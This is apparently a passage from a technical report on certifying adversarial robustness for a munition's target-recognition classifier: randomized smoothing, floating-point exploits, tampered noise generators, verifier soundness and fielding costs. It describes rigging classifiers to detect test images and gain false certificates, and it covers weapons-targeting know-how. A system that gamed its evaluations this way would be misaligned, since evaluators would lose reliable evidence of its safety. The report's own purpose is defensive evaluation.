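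Rounding can let the last digits of a noisy pixel reveal the original value, which the noise is supposed to hide. For example, on a computer that keeps only three significant digits, adding noise of 0.00123 to a pixel with the value 0 gives 0.00123. A pixel with the value 0.824 would need noise of −0.82277 to reach the same result, but the nearest available number is −0.823, which gives 0.001. So 0.00123 can be a noisy copy of the first pixel but never of the second.

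Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a single pixel that exploits rounding. It checks whether subtracting 210/255 from a noisy value *z* and adding it back returns exactly *z*. This practically always happens when the original pixel was 210/255, but only about 46 per cent of the time when it was 0. With *σ* = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and a deliberately simple statistical bound, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. That certificate is false, because the majority vote at 0, which is only 0.82 away, goes to the other class. The usual Clopper–Pearson bound would have given an even larger false radius of 1.9.

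Taking more noisy copies cannot correct this, because the fault is in the proof's central assumption. The theorem relies on two similar images having overlapping sets of possible noisy copies, so that the votes on one image's copies limit the votes on the other's. In floating point, each noisy pixel may reveal only a little about its original value, but thousands of pixels together can reveal which image was copied. For a CIFAR-10 image with at least half its values above 4 grey levels, Voráček and Hein estimate that there is a second image, differing by at most two grey levels anywhere, that could produce only about 2 in 10 million of the first image's noisy copies. A sample of 100,000 copies would probably contain none that both images could produce.

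They then built an image classifier on this principle. With *σ* = 1, the procedure could certify a radius of 3.81 around a chosen image. Raising 512 of the image's 3,072 values by one grey level, a change with an L2 norm of less than 0.09, reduced the vote from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. They also considered 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, and proved that a classifier exists with a certificate of radius 3 on every image, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

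No one would produce such a classifier by accident, and on ordinary networks Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard certificates and ones that allow for rounding. In one comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the two kinds of certified accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every noise level and radius. Jin and colleagues claimed a more general attack in 2022, reporting that floating-point errors could break smoothing certificates. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce that result, as they report in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper. One possible reason is that the attack judged success from a sampled vote without a confidence interval, so it may have counted chance fluctuations as changes of class.

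The danger is that a dishonest contractor could rig the certificates. Voráček and Hein describe a company that combines an ordinary network with a rigged one, which takes over only when the image is very close to a known test image. The product would behave normally in use and receive excellent certificates in the test. They compare this with the car makers whose engines detected emissions tests. Inspecting the architecture would not reveal the trick, because the rigged classifier needs only weighted sums and ReLUs. The contractor needs the test images to build it, so the Department of Defense's requirement for a test set that developers never see is a good defence, as long as nobody leaks the set.

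A better defence is to remove the flaw. In the repaired procedure, the network receives noisy images whose pixel values are whole grey levels. Instead of adding floating-point noise to each pixel, the software uses random integers to pick the noisy value from a list, whose probabilities it has calculated in advance to as many digits as necessary. Rounding to whole levels is then a fixed step that the evaluator can treat as part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies. On the rigged one-pixel example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, safely below 0.82.

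The repair adds almost no computing time in the laboratory. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies per image, certification took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65 when every image used the same noise. Drawing new noise for each image raised the time to 129 seconds, although Voráček and Hein attribute the slow sampling to the implementation. A fielded munition needs fresh noise, so its developers would have to make this step faster. They would also have to round the image after the preprocessing software rescales it, because rescaling produces pixel values that fall between whole levels.

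Smoothing also requires the base classifier to treat each noisy copy separately. Voráček and Hein describe a program that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards, which can easily receive a false certificate. A seeker could violate this requirement less obviously if its tracker remembers earlier frames and tends to keep the class it has already chosen, because the first few noisy copies may then determine the votes of all the others. The evaluator should therefore certify the classifier without the tracker, or reset the tracker's memory before each copy.

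### The source of the noise

Even the repaired procedure needs a source of fair random numbers, which an enemy might tamper with. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) studies an attacker who can access only the random number generator used for smoothing. This attacker can raise or lower the certified radius by altering the generator's output, which changes the distribution of the noise.

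A corrupted noise generator can inflate the certified radius because the radius is *σ* times a number that depends on the votes, and the software does not check that the noise matches the assumed *σ*. If the software assumes *σ* = 0.5 but the generator supplies noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, an image with 99 per cent of the votes gets a radius of 1.16 when the evidence supports only 0.58. Noise that is stronger than intended has the opposite effect. It makes the network less certain, so the munition may fail to engage real targets.

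An attack of this kind requires access to the supply chain or the software, and someone with that access could probably do worse. But the paper cites a precedent in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency used to compromise the security company RSA's software libraries. A government laboratory can protect its certificates by supplying its own random numbers. The munition's generator is harder to check, because the testers must examine the one that goes into production and make sure nobody can predict its output from a captured example. Deterministic certificates need no noise, so they avoid this problem.

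### False proofs from verifiers

Deterministic verifiers also have rounding problems. Voráček and Hein cite work by Jia and Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues showing that numerical errors could lead satisfiability and mixed-integer solvers to certify false properties. Voráček and Hein consider the problem fixable because a verifier can widen its bounds enough to cover any rounding error, and many already do.

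*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes an example network for which rounding caused a published program to calculate a Lipschitz constant of zero. The network takes one number, *x*, and has two outputs, a tiny weight times *x* and the negative of that product. Its class depends only on the sign of *x*, so the distance to a change of class is the size of *x*. A Lipschitz constant of zero means that no change to the input can affect the scores, so the program would give an input of 0.1 a practically unlimited radius instead of the correct 0.1. The formally verified certifier returned a positive bound, about 7.3 × 10⁻¹², for the same network.

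For Lipschitz networks in normal use, rounding is probably a minor issue. Voráček and Hein estimate the error in single precision at around one part in 100 million, and these networks do not magnify small errors much. The software can also track the error as it runs. This supports the preference for deterministic certificates in *LipNeXt*, although the mathematical guarantee is "absolute" for the actual program only if someone has dealt with the rounding.

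A verifier usually analyses a mathematical description of the network, which may differ slightly from what the seeker's processor computes because the processor rounds. In three-digit arithmetic, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results, and a network adds millions of numbers. Smoothing has an advantage here because the evaluator can collect the votes from the actual processor, so any rounding inside the network becomes part of the base classifier.

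The organisers of the annual verification competition changed their rules in 2026 because of such small differences. Tools in the competition either prove a property or submit a counterexample, and earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Suppose "tank" outscores "truck" on every permitted image, and the smallest margin is 0.00005. One tool could correctly prove that "tank" always wins, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the earlier rules would also accept the image with the smallest margin as a counterexample from another tool.

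Ladner and colleagues report that, under the new rules, the organisers run every counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. The input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output does too, the counterexample stands and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the standard program also rounds numbers and no test can settle the closest cases for every computer. An evaluator of the seeker could avoid most of these cases by using the verifier to prove that "tank" scores highest by at least 0.001, or by whatever margin exceeds the rounding error on the munition's chip.

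Verifiers are complicated programs and contain ordinary bugs, which can produce false proofs just as rounding can. These bugs are hard to find because when nobody can produce a counterexample to a claimed proof, the proof may be correct or the counterexample may be well hidden. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by planting counterexamples. It trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks would miss the 206 planted errors. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases has a bug.

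*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of problems based on this idea, all of which had counterexamples. In the 2026 version, several tools also received credit for proving 14 of the 60 properties. A mixture makes a better test, because a tool that never reports a proof would look perfect if every property were false.

The 2026 results are mostly reassuring about the best tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave 3,164 correct answers in the main part of the competition, and its only penalty was on a soundness problem. Vibecheck came second with no penalties, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. NeuralSAT came fourth with 94 penalties, eight of them on the soundness problems.

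These counts include penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not rates of false proofs. The worst total, 955, came from a tool whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Still, even a single penalty in about 3,000 answers makes it hard to reject smoothing for an error rate of one in a thousand while treating deterministic tools as beyond doubt. Smoothing's error rate at least has a known upper limit if the software is correct, but nobody can calculate the probability of a bug in either kind of program.

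Some benchmarks may not reveal false proofs. In one set of 200 problems on vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have found a better method for these networks, but it received ten penalties elsewhere. The set's creators had also removed most images with adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

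An authority should also check what a "proved" result from each tool guarantees. SobolBox, another competitor, samples a network's outputs to search for extremes, then reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. The description of PyRAT, a French verifier that came third, guarantees soundness under floating-point rounding when the tool runs on an ordinary processor, but gives no such guarantee for the graphics processors it uses on large networks.

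The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. That would help accreditation a great deal, because the contractor could use any verifier, including one written by an AI, and the government laboratory would need to trust only a much simpler checking program. Until then, the laboratory can plant counterexamples in networks similar to the seeker's and test the verifier on those before relying on it.

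### Certificates that hold only on average

Every certificate discussed so far offers a pointwise guarantee, which applies to each certified image. For smoothing, that guarantee has a small chance of failure that depends on the noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposed proxy certificates in November 2026. These offer a marginal guarantee, which holds only on average over many images, but they need far fewer runs of the network.

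The method starts with a calibration set of a few hundred clean images like those the system will process, which need no labels. The developers compute an ordinary smoothing certificate for each image and mark those that fail. They then add noise to each image once and record how confident the network is in its class. In use, a quick check called the proxy adds noise once to a new image and approves the classification if the confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a classification that an attack has changed. An attack within the radius cannot change the class of a certified image, so only the marked images can lead to false approvals.

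Conformal risk control, a statistical technique for keeping an average error below a chosen level, determines the threshold. Let *n* be the number of calibration images, *r* the radius and *τ* the highest tolerable rate of false approvals. The developers choose the lowest threshold for which

(1 + number of marked images approved) / (*n* + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*τ*) − *r*/*σ*).

The extra 1 on the left is there because the next image might turn out to be a false approval. The right-hand side accounts for the attack, using the same inequality that limits the runner-up's gain in the smoothing theorem. With *τ* = 0.05, *r* = 0.14 and *σ* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.027, because an attack of that size can raise an approval rate of 2.7 per cent to no more than 5 per cent. A calibration set of 500 images may then include up to 12 approved images that lack a certificate. At radius 0.5 it may include only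 one. At 0.75 the right-hand side is smaller than 1/501, so no threshold that approves anything can satisfy the condition. This would explain why the basic method has no ImageNet results at that radius.

| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | Certified or approved (%) | Also correct (%) | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1 | 56.1 | 2,000 | Pointwise |
| Proxy alone | 56.1 | 48.5 | 51 | Marginal |
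| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4 | not given | 829 | Marginal |
| *LipNeXt* | not given | 41.2 | 1 | Pointwise |

The proxy falsely approved 2.29 per cent of images, less than half the permitted rate. The combined method seems to approve more images than smoothing alone (72.35 against 70.06 per cent), but the difference is also 2.29 points and consists of approvals that no certificate supports. The guarantee also limits false approvals as a share of all images, whereas someone deciding whether to engage cares about the images that the proxy approves. About 4 per cent of those (2.29 / 56.11), or one in 25, are false approvals.

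A false approval is a more serious failure here than a false smoothing certificate. If smoothing wrongly certifies an image because of an unlucky noise sample, new noise will almost certainly correct the mistake. But under the marginal guarantee, the proxy can be wrong about the same image nearly every time, as long as such images are rare in the calibration set. An enemy who finds one can present it often. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the false approval rate for a particular set can exceed the limit. In one experiment with no attack, the rate of false approvals was 5.79 per cent.

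The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the clean version of each future image must come from the same source as the calibration images, so that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. The attacker may alter the image afterwards but must not influence which scene the camera sees. The paper states that its main assumption is that the adversary does not control the distribution of the data. It adds that the rate can exceed the limit in rare classes and in some regions of the data.

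War violates that assumption in several ways. The enemy decides where to put vehicles and moves them after seeing which ones survive. Crews fire at targets they have selected, in places and seasons that the calibration set may not include. New paint or netting changes the clean images. The paper recommends recalibrating on a few recent images when conditions change, but a munition that explodes on its target may not send its images back. The programme would also have to be sure that any images it recovered were free of attacks.

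Certified accuracy depends on a similar assumption about scenes. If the scenes change, a smoothing or Lipschitz classifier may certify fewer images or more wrong answers, but each certificate still correctly describes how the classifier responds to small changes to the image. A proxy's approvals, however, lose their basis when the scenes change. The munition would keep approving images, with no sign in the approvals that the error rate had risen.

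For these reasons, a proxy should not determine whether a weapon may engage. The paper suggests more modest uses, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run a full certificate. A test team could do both by screening tens of thousands of images from many ranges, angles and backgrounds with the proxy, then computing full certificates for the situations where approvals are rare.

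## Can the fielded model be certified at a bearable cost?

Randomized smoothing makes it practical to certify a classifier like the seeker's on a set of test images in a laboratory, where the computation can run for weeks. Certifying answers in flight is much harder because a munition has only a few seconds and a small computer. It is also much harder to certify a detector, which has to find the vehicle before anything can classify it. Both smoothing and deterministic certificates stop applying when engineers change the network.

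### Verifiers on perception networks

The best public measure of deterministic verification is the annual competition whose 2026 results Ladner and colleagues report. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and loses nothing for running out of time. The researchers who contribute a set of problems choose its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. Every tool runs on a rented cloud computer of the same price, and the teams behind the leading tools all chose one with a single graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a test laboratory could easily afford.

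The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. That figure is a poor guide to how well it would do on a seeker's network, because nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on problem sets closer to perception tasks, alongside its results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. "Refuted" means the tool found a counterexample.

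| Problem set | Parameters | Input values | Average time limit, 2026 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs (18 problems) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 17 proved, 1 refuted | 18 proved |
| Vision transformers, thumbnails (200) | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 proved | 123 proved |
| Cut-down YOLO detector (72) | not given | 8,112 | 5 minutes | 61 proved | 66 proved |
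| Collins Aerospace network (6) | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour | 6 refuted | 6 refuted |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (200) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 100 proved, 29 refuted | 127 proved, 33 refuted |

The 18 proofs out of 18 are somewhat encouraging because VGG-16, though older, is a full-size image classifier. But the problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and a proof about one pixel is far easier because few of the network's ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. Eighteen proofs also cannot establish a certified accuracy. A solve rate can be high because the perturbation sets are very small. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems in another group, about camera movement, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

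The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny. A standard "base" vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as either of them. They classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of unattacked thumbnails correctly, and the attacker may change each value by just one level out of 255. The set also excludes images that a simple method could certify, so 123 out of 200 is a success rate on hard cases, not a certified accuracy. Still, the best general-purpose verifier left more than a third of these cases unresolved on networks far too small for a weapon.

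The competition's version of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, keeps the output format of YOLOv2 but has a much smaller network and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Full-size YOLO detectors commonly take images of 640 by 640 pixels, which have about 150 times as many values. The Collins Aerospace network has roughly as many inputs as these full-size detectors. In both years α,β-CROWN refuted all six of that network's properties and proved none. This shows that verifiers can find attacks on networks with large inputs, but not whether they could prove a true property of one.

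In 2025 another tool, NNV, reported 71 proofs on the YOLO set and 190 on the CIFAR-100 set. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200 CIFAR-100 properties, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must have been false. NNV's developers say one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. A programme should therefore be wary of choosing a verifier by its solve rate.

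Training a network for certification helps, but checking it still takes a lot of computing. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way and checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, using about 830 hours of computing without producing an answer. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to two levels, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent. The share of checks that ran out of time rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to check.

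A government laboratory would also need people who know the verification tools well. One entrant, SuperSimple, uses only standard techniques to show what a non-specialist could achieve. It proved 8 of the 72 YOLO properties and none of the CIFAR-100 ones.

### Smoothing in the laboratory

Certifying one image by smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, so a test set of 10,000 images needs 100 million to a billion runs.

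The computing cost is negligible for a weapons programme. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds to compute an ordinary smoothing certificate for one ImageNet photograph, using 100,000 noisy copies on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 10,000 images would take one processor about 343 hours, or two weeks, and cost about $700 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Each image is a separate job, so ten processors would finish in about a day and a half.

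Cheaper methods can reduce it further. Lin and colleagues compared several on ImageNet with *σ* = 0.5.

| Method | Seconds per image | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 123.5 | 45.4 |
| Number of copies chosen for each image | 109.9 | 41.0 |
| Statistical test that can stop early | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| Second network that predicts the vote | 6.2 | 48.1 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 10.8 | 58.2 |

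The base networks in the first four rows were trained on noisy images. The early-stopping method is the most attractive for accreditation. It draws noisy copies only until the evidence is strong enough, and it still samples the real network. It cut the time by four fifths with no loss of certified accuracy. The method that predicts the vote is faster, but Lin and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee, and preparing the second network takes 180 to 190 hours.

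Laplace-bridged smoothing (April 2026), the approximation by Lin and colleagues discussed earlier, runs the network once and calculates how its internal features would respond to a very small change. It assumes that the features change linearly with the noise and that the noise spreads the final scores only slightly, in a bell curve.

The proportionality assumption is reasonable only for small noise. With *σ* = 0.5, a typical draw moves a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by about 194 in the L2 norm, and a calculation made at the clean image cannot show how the network behaves that far away. This probably explains the method's suspiciously good results on networks trained without noise. Those networks fail on noisy images, but the approximation never runs them on any. The laboratory has little reason to accept this risk when the early-stopping method can certify 10,000 images in under three days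 on one processor.

### Smoothing in flight

A seeker that records 30 images a second would need 3 million network runs a second to certify each image with 100,000 copies. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, that would take about 3,700 A100s.

The munition needs far fewer copies if it only has to determine whether it may engage. Under the rule discussed earlier, it may engage only on a certified "tank" with a radius of at least 1.0. With *σ* = 0.5, this requires a vote share of at least Φ(1.0/0.5), or 97.7 per cent. If all *n* copies vote "tank", the lower bound on the share is 0.001^(1/*n*), which reaches 97.7 per cent at *n* = 301. With 1,000 copies, the bound still reaches 97.7 per cent if up to nine vote for something else.

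The munition also needs to certify only the frame on which it decides to engage, but 301 runs are still a lot for a small computer. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a palm-sized computer for robots and drones, Lin and colleagues ran SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, on 100,000 noisy copies of a thumbnail in 33.3 seconds, or about 3,000 runs a second. The seeker's image has 49 times as many pixels, so the same design might manage about 60 runs a second. The 301 copies would then take five seconds, during which a munition travelling at 300 metres per second would cover 1.5 kilometres.

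A more powerful processor could bring this below a second, but every round would then use more power, produce more heat and cost more. Laplace-bridged smoothing took 2.8 seconds for a thumbnail on the same computer with a larger network, so it would be too slow to run on every frame even if its guarantee were sound. Proxy certificates need about 50 runs, but they hold only on average, and only if the enemy does not choose the scenes.

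Lipschitz networks solve the timing problem because a single run produces the certificate. The two-billion-parameter models in *LipNeXt* would occupy about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but a four-class seeker could presumably use a much smaller one. Lipschitz networks seem the more promising option for certificates in flight, provided the programme can accept the accuracy it measures on its own thermal images.

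### Detectors and trackers

The classifier in the example receives an image that already shows one candidate vehicle. In practice, a detector may have to find that vehicle in a larger scene. *LipSSD* (2026), which tries to make a common type of detector more robust, explains why detectors are harder to certify. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, each with coordinates and class scores. Software then deletes low-confidence boxes and removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident of several overlapping boxes.

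These steps turn small changes in score into large changes in output. If the confidence threshold is 0.50, a change that lowers a tank's score from 0.501 to 0.499 removes the tank from the output. If two overlapping boxes score 0.71 for "tank" and 0.70 for "truck", and the software keeps only one box per object, a slight change in the scores can change which box it keeps.

Smoothing also needs a new theorem, because coordinates are numbers and noisy copies can't vote on them as they do on classes. Averaging the coordinates doesn't work well, because a few wildly wrong boxes can drag the average a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, used the median instead and obtained the first certified defence against L2 attacks that works with any detector and requires no retraining. If *f* returns a single number, such as the column of a box's left edge, the smoothed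 version is

*g*(*x*) = median of *f*(*x* + *ε*).

The guarantee follows from the same inequality as for classes. Suppose *σ* = 0.5, the attacker may make changes of up to 0.5, and 84 per cent of the noisy copies of the clean image put the left edge at or before column 70. An attack cannot reduce that share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.84) − 1), which is about 50 per cent, so the median stays at or before column 70. The 16th percentile of the left edges gives the lower limit in the same way. In general, under an attack of size *r*, the median stays between the Φ(−*r*/*σ*) and Φ(*r*/*σ*) percentiles of those copies, apart from sampling error.

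Such limits may still be too loose to be useful. Suppose they guarantee that no edge of a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high moves by more than 10 pixels. If all four edges move inwards by 10 pixels, the box shrinks to 80 by 30 pixels and covers only 48 per cent of the original, which is below the 50 per cent overlap that a common test requires for a correct detection. *LipSSD* cites work that bounds this worst-case overlap directly with formal verification, but only for detectors that look for a single object.

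The evaluator must also match the boxes in one noisy copy to those in another, although the copies may differ in the number and order of their boxes. Heavy noise makes detectors less accurate. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which applies median smoothing to the automatic scoring of picture quality, notes that a denoising network in front of the detector improves its accuracy. This adds another network to every run, and *LipSSD* already considers such methods difficult to deploy where a detector must respond quickly. *LipSSD* limits how much parts of the detector can magnify a change, but it tests the result with attacks and offers no certificate.

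The YOLO problems in the competition avoid most of these difficulties. The network proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells, and the property requires only that at least one of these 845 boxes still has the right object with enough confidence. This is checked before non-maximum suppression, so even with a proof, a more confident "truck" box could replace the "tank" box, or false vehicles could appear elsewhere in the scene. A weapon would need proof of a stronger property.

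An uncertified detector can also undermine a certified classifier. If the detector crops the scene for the classifier, an attack that moves the detector's box by one pixel shifts the whole crop. For the tank in the earlier example, a one-pixel shift changes the image by about 7.1 in the L2 norm, far outside the classifier's certified set.

A tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, has the same problem over time. In five seconds the seeker records 150 frames. If the enemy changes each frame by an L2 norm of 1.0, the change to the whole sequence has a norm of √150, or about 12. If an evaluator smooths the sequence as one input and certifies a radius of 1.0, the certificate covers a change of only 0.08 per frame when the enemy spreads the change evenly. Certifying frames separately is better. If the munition engages only after a certified "tank" in four of the last five frames, each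 certificate still applies to its own frame. But this rule multiplies the computation needed in flight, and it doesn't guarantee that all the frames show the same vehicle.

### When the fielded network is a different function

A certificate applies to one exact function from images to classes. The most serious mismatch, noted earlier, occurs when the laboratory certifies the vote but the munition runs only the base network. The certificate then provides no evidence about the munition's answer, even on a clean image. Changing the base network's answer at a single point doesn't alter the vote, because the random noise has no chance of landing exactly on that point. Two networks could therefore have identical certificates while one classifies the clean image as "tank" and the other as "background".

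Less obvious mismatches arise when engineers prepare the network for the munition's processor. They may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, remove weights that seem unimportant, or convert the network to a format that the chip's software can run. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate the effects of such conversion. They can check ordinary accuracy by rerunning the test images and comparing the original network's answers with the converted one's. This comparison isn't enough to check robustness, because the two versions could agree on every clean test image and differ on an altered one.

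The competition includes three traffic-sign classifiers with extreme compression, which store most or all of their weights as +1 or −1. The best classified 96 per cent of German signs correctly. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of 45 robustness properties, for changes of between 1 and 15 grey levels. In 2026 it found counterexamples to 36, and it proved none in either year. There was no uncompressed version for comparison, so compression may not be the cause of these failures. But the results show that a heavily compressed network can be accurate and still very easy to fool.

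Engineers can sometimes carry a certificate over to the converted network. Suppose they prove that converting a Lipschitz network changes each class score by at most 0.05 anywhere in the certified set. The lead of "tank" over the runner-up can then shrink by at most 0.1. In the earlier example, the lead was 1.4 and the radius 0.99, so the new radius is 1.3/√2, or 0.92. The proof has to cover the whole set, because measuring the differences on test images could miss the largest.

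Smoothing makes this easier, since its theorem uses only the vote share. If the converted network disagrees with the original on at most a share *d* of the noisy copies, the share for "tank" can fall by at most *d*, and testers can estimate *d* by sampling. Suppose the original network won 99,000 of 100,000 votes, giving a radius of about 1.15. The testers run the converted network on 1,000 of the same noisy copies and find no disagreement. With 99.9 per cent confidence, *d* is then below 0.7 per cent, and the radius is still 1.05. This check takes a hundredth of the original computing and raises the chance of a false certificate from 0.1 to at most 0.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues note that Ugare and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 for speeding up certification after such changes.

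The most direct solution is to certify the converted network on the munition's own processor. At 60 runs a second, processing 100,000 copies of an image takes almost half an hour, so 1,000 images would take 19 days on one unit, or about a day on a bench of 20.

### Certifying again after an update

Retraining changes the network more than conversion does. If the retrained network disagrees with the old one on 5 per cent of noisy copies, the radius in the same example falls from 1.15 to about 0.77, and the evaluator should probably repeat the whole calculation to get a new certificate.

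With ordinary smoothing, a monthly update and 10,000 test images, this takes about 4,100 hours of computing a year, which is less than half the time available on a single A100. Weekly updates would need only about two A100s. A deterministic verifier could need as much computing time per update for a far smaller network. For the wider CIFAR-10 classifier described above, the checks that timed out took nearly 400 hours by themselves.

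New images are likely to cost much more than computing. If the enemy starts painting trucks with stripes and the contractor retrains the network to recognise them, certificates on pictures of plain trucks provide little evidence about the painted ones. The seeker's test programme used 1,000 separate approaches, and repeating them all at an assumed 20 a day would take 50 flying days, which is too long for monthly updates. The testers can reuse the old images for conditions that haven't changed and fly only the new ones, but every reuse gives the contractor another chance to learn which changes improve the score. The laboratory can slow this by reporting less detail about individual images.

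An urgent update may also produce a network that recognises painted trucks days or weeks before its certificates are ready. The authority then has to choose between fielding the uncertified network, which handles the new threat, and keeping a certified one that doesn't. The uncertified network may well be safer against the enemy's current paint, and the laboratory could first certify a few hundred images overnight to check that robustness hasn't fallen sharply.

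### Faster verifiers and larger models

Verification tools have improved quickly. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 186 standard checks on them, most in about two seconds or less. It also solved 160 problems in the CIFAR-100 set, up from 129 a year earlier. Both runs used the same type of computer, so the gain came from better software. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written with an AI assistant, which suggests that progress could speed up.

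The record on larger perception networks is less impressive. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved two fewer properties of the vision transformers than in 2025 and five more of the YOLO detector. These networks are still miniature. The images can vary between years, so small differences mean little, but nothing in these results suggests that verifiers will soon handle full-size detectors. Meanwhile, developers keep increasing the size and resolution of ordinary networks, and the CIFAR-10 example shows that even a wider version of the same design can be harder to verify.

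Lipschitz networks are an exception, because larger models can help certification. *LipNeXt* reports that most earlier designs had at most 32 million parameters and improved little when enlarged, but its own networks kept improving as their layers widened. The evidence so far comes from classifiers, not detectors.

A seeker that separates four classes might not need a model as large as the newest ones, though the pessimists also assume that a weapon does. Its power supply and processor limit the model's size anyway. A programme could choose the largest network that its verifier can handle and measure the resulting loss of accuracy. For a simple classifier, the gap might then close within a few years, but a detector that has to search a cluttered scene probably needs more capacity.

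Faster chips would help smoothing in flight less than one might expect. On any chip, a certificate with a radius of 1.0 takes at least 301 times as much computing as a single answer. Designers could instead use the extra speed for a larger network and a sharper image, which improve every engagement, including those in which nobody attacks the seeker.
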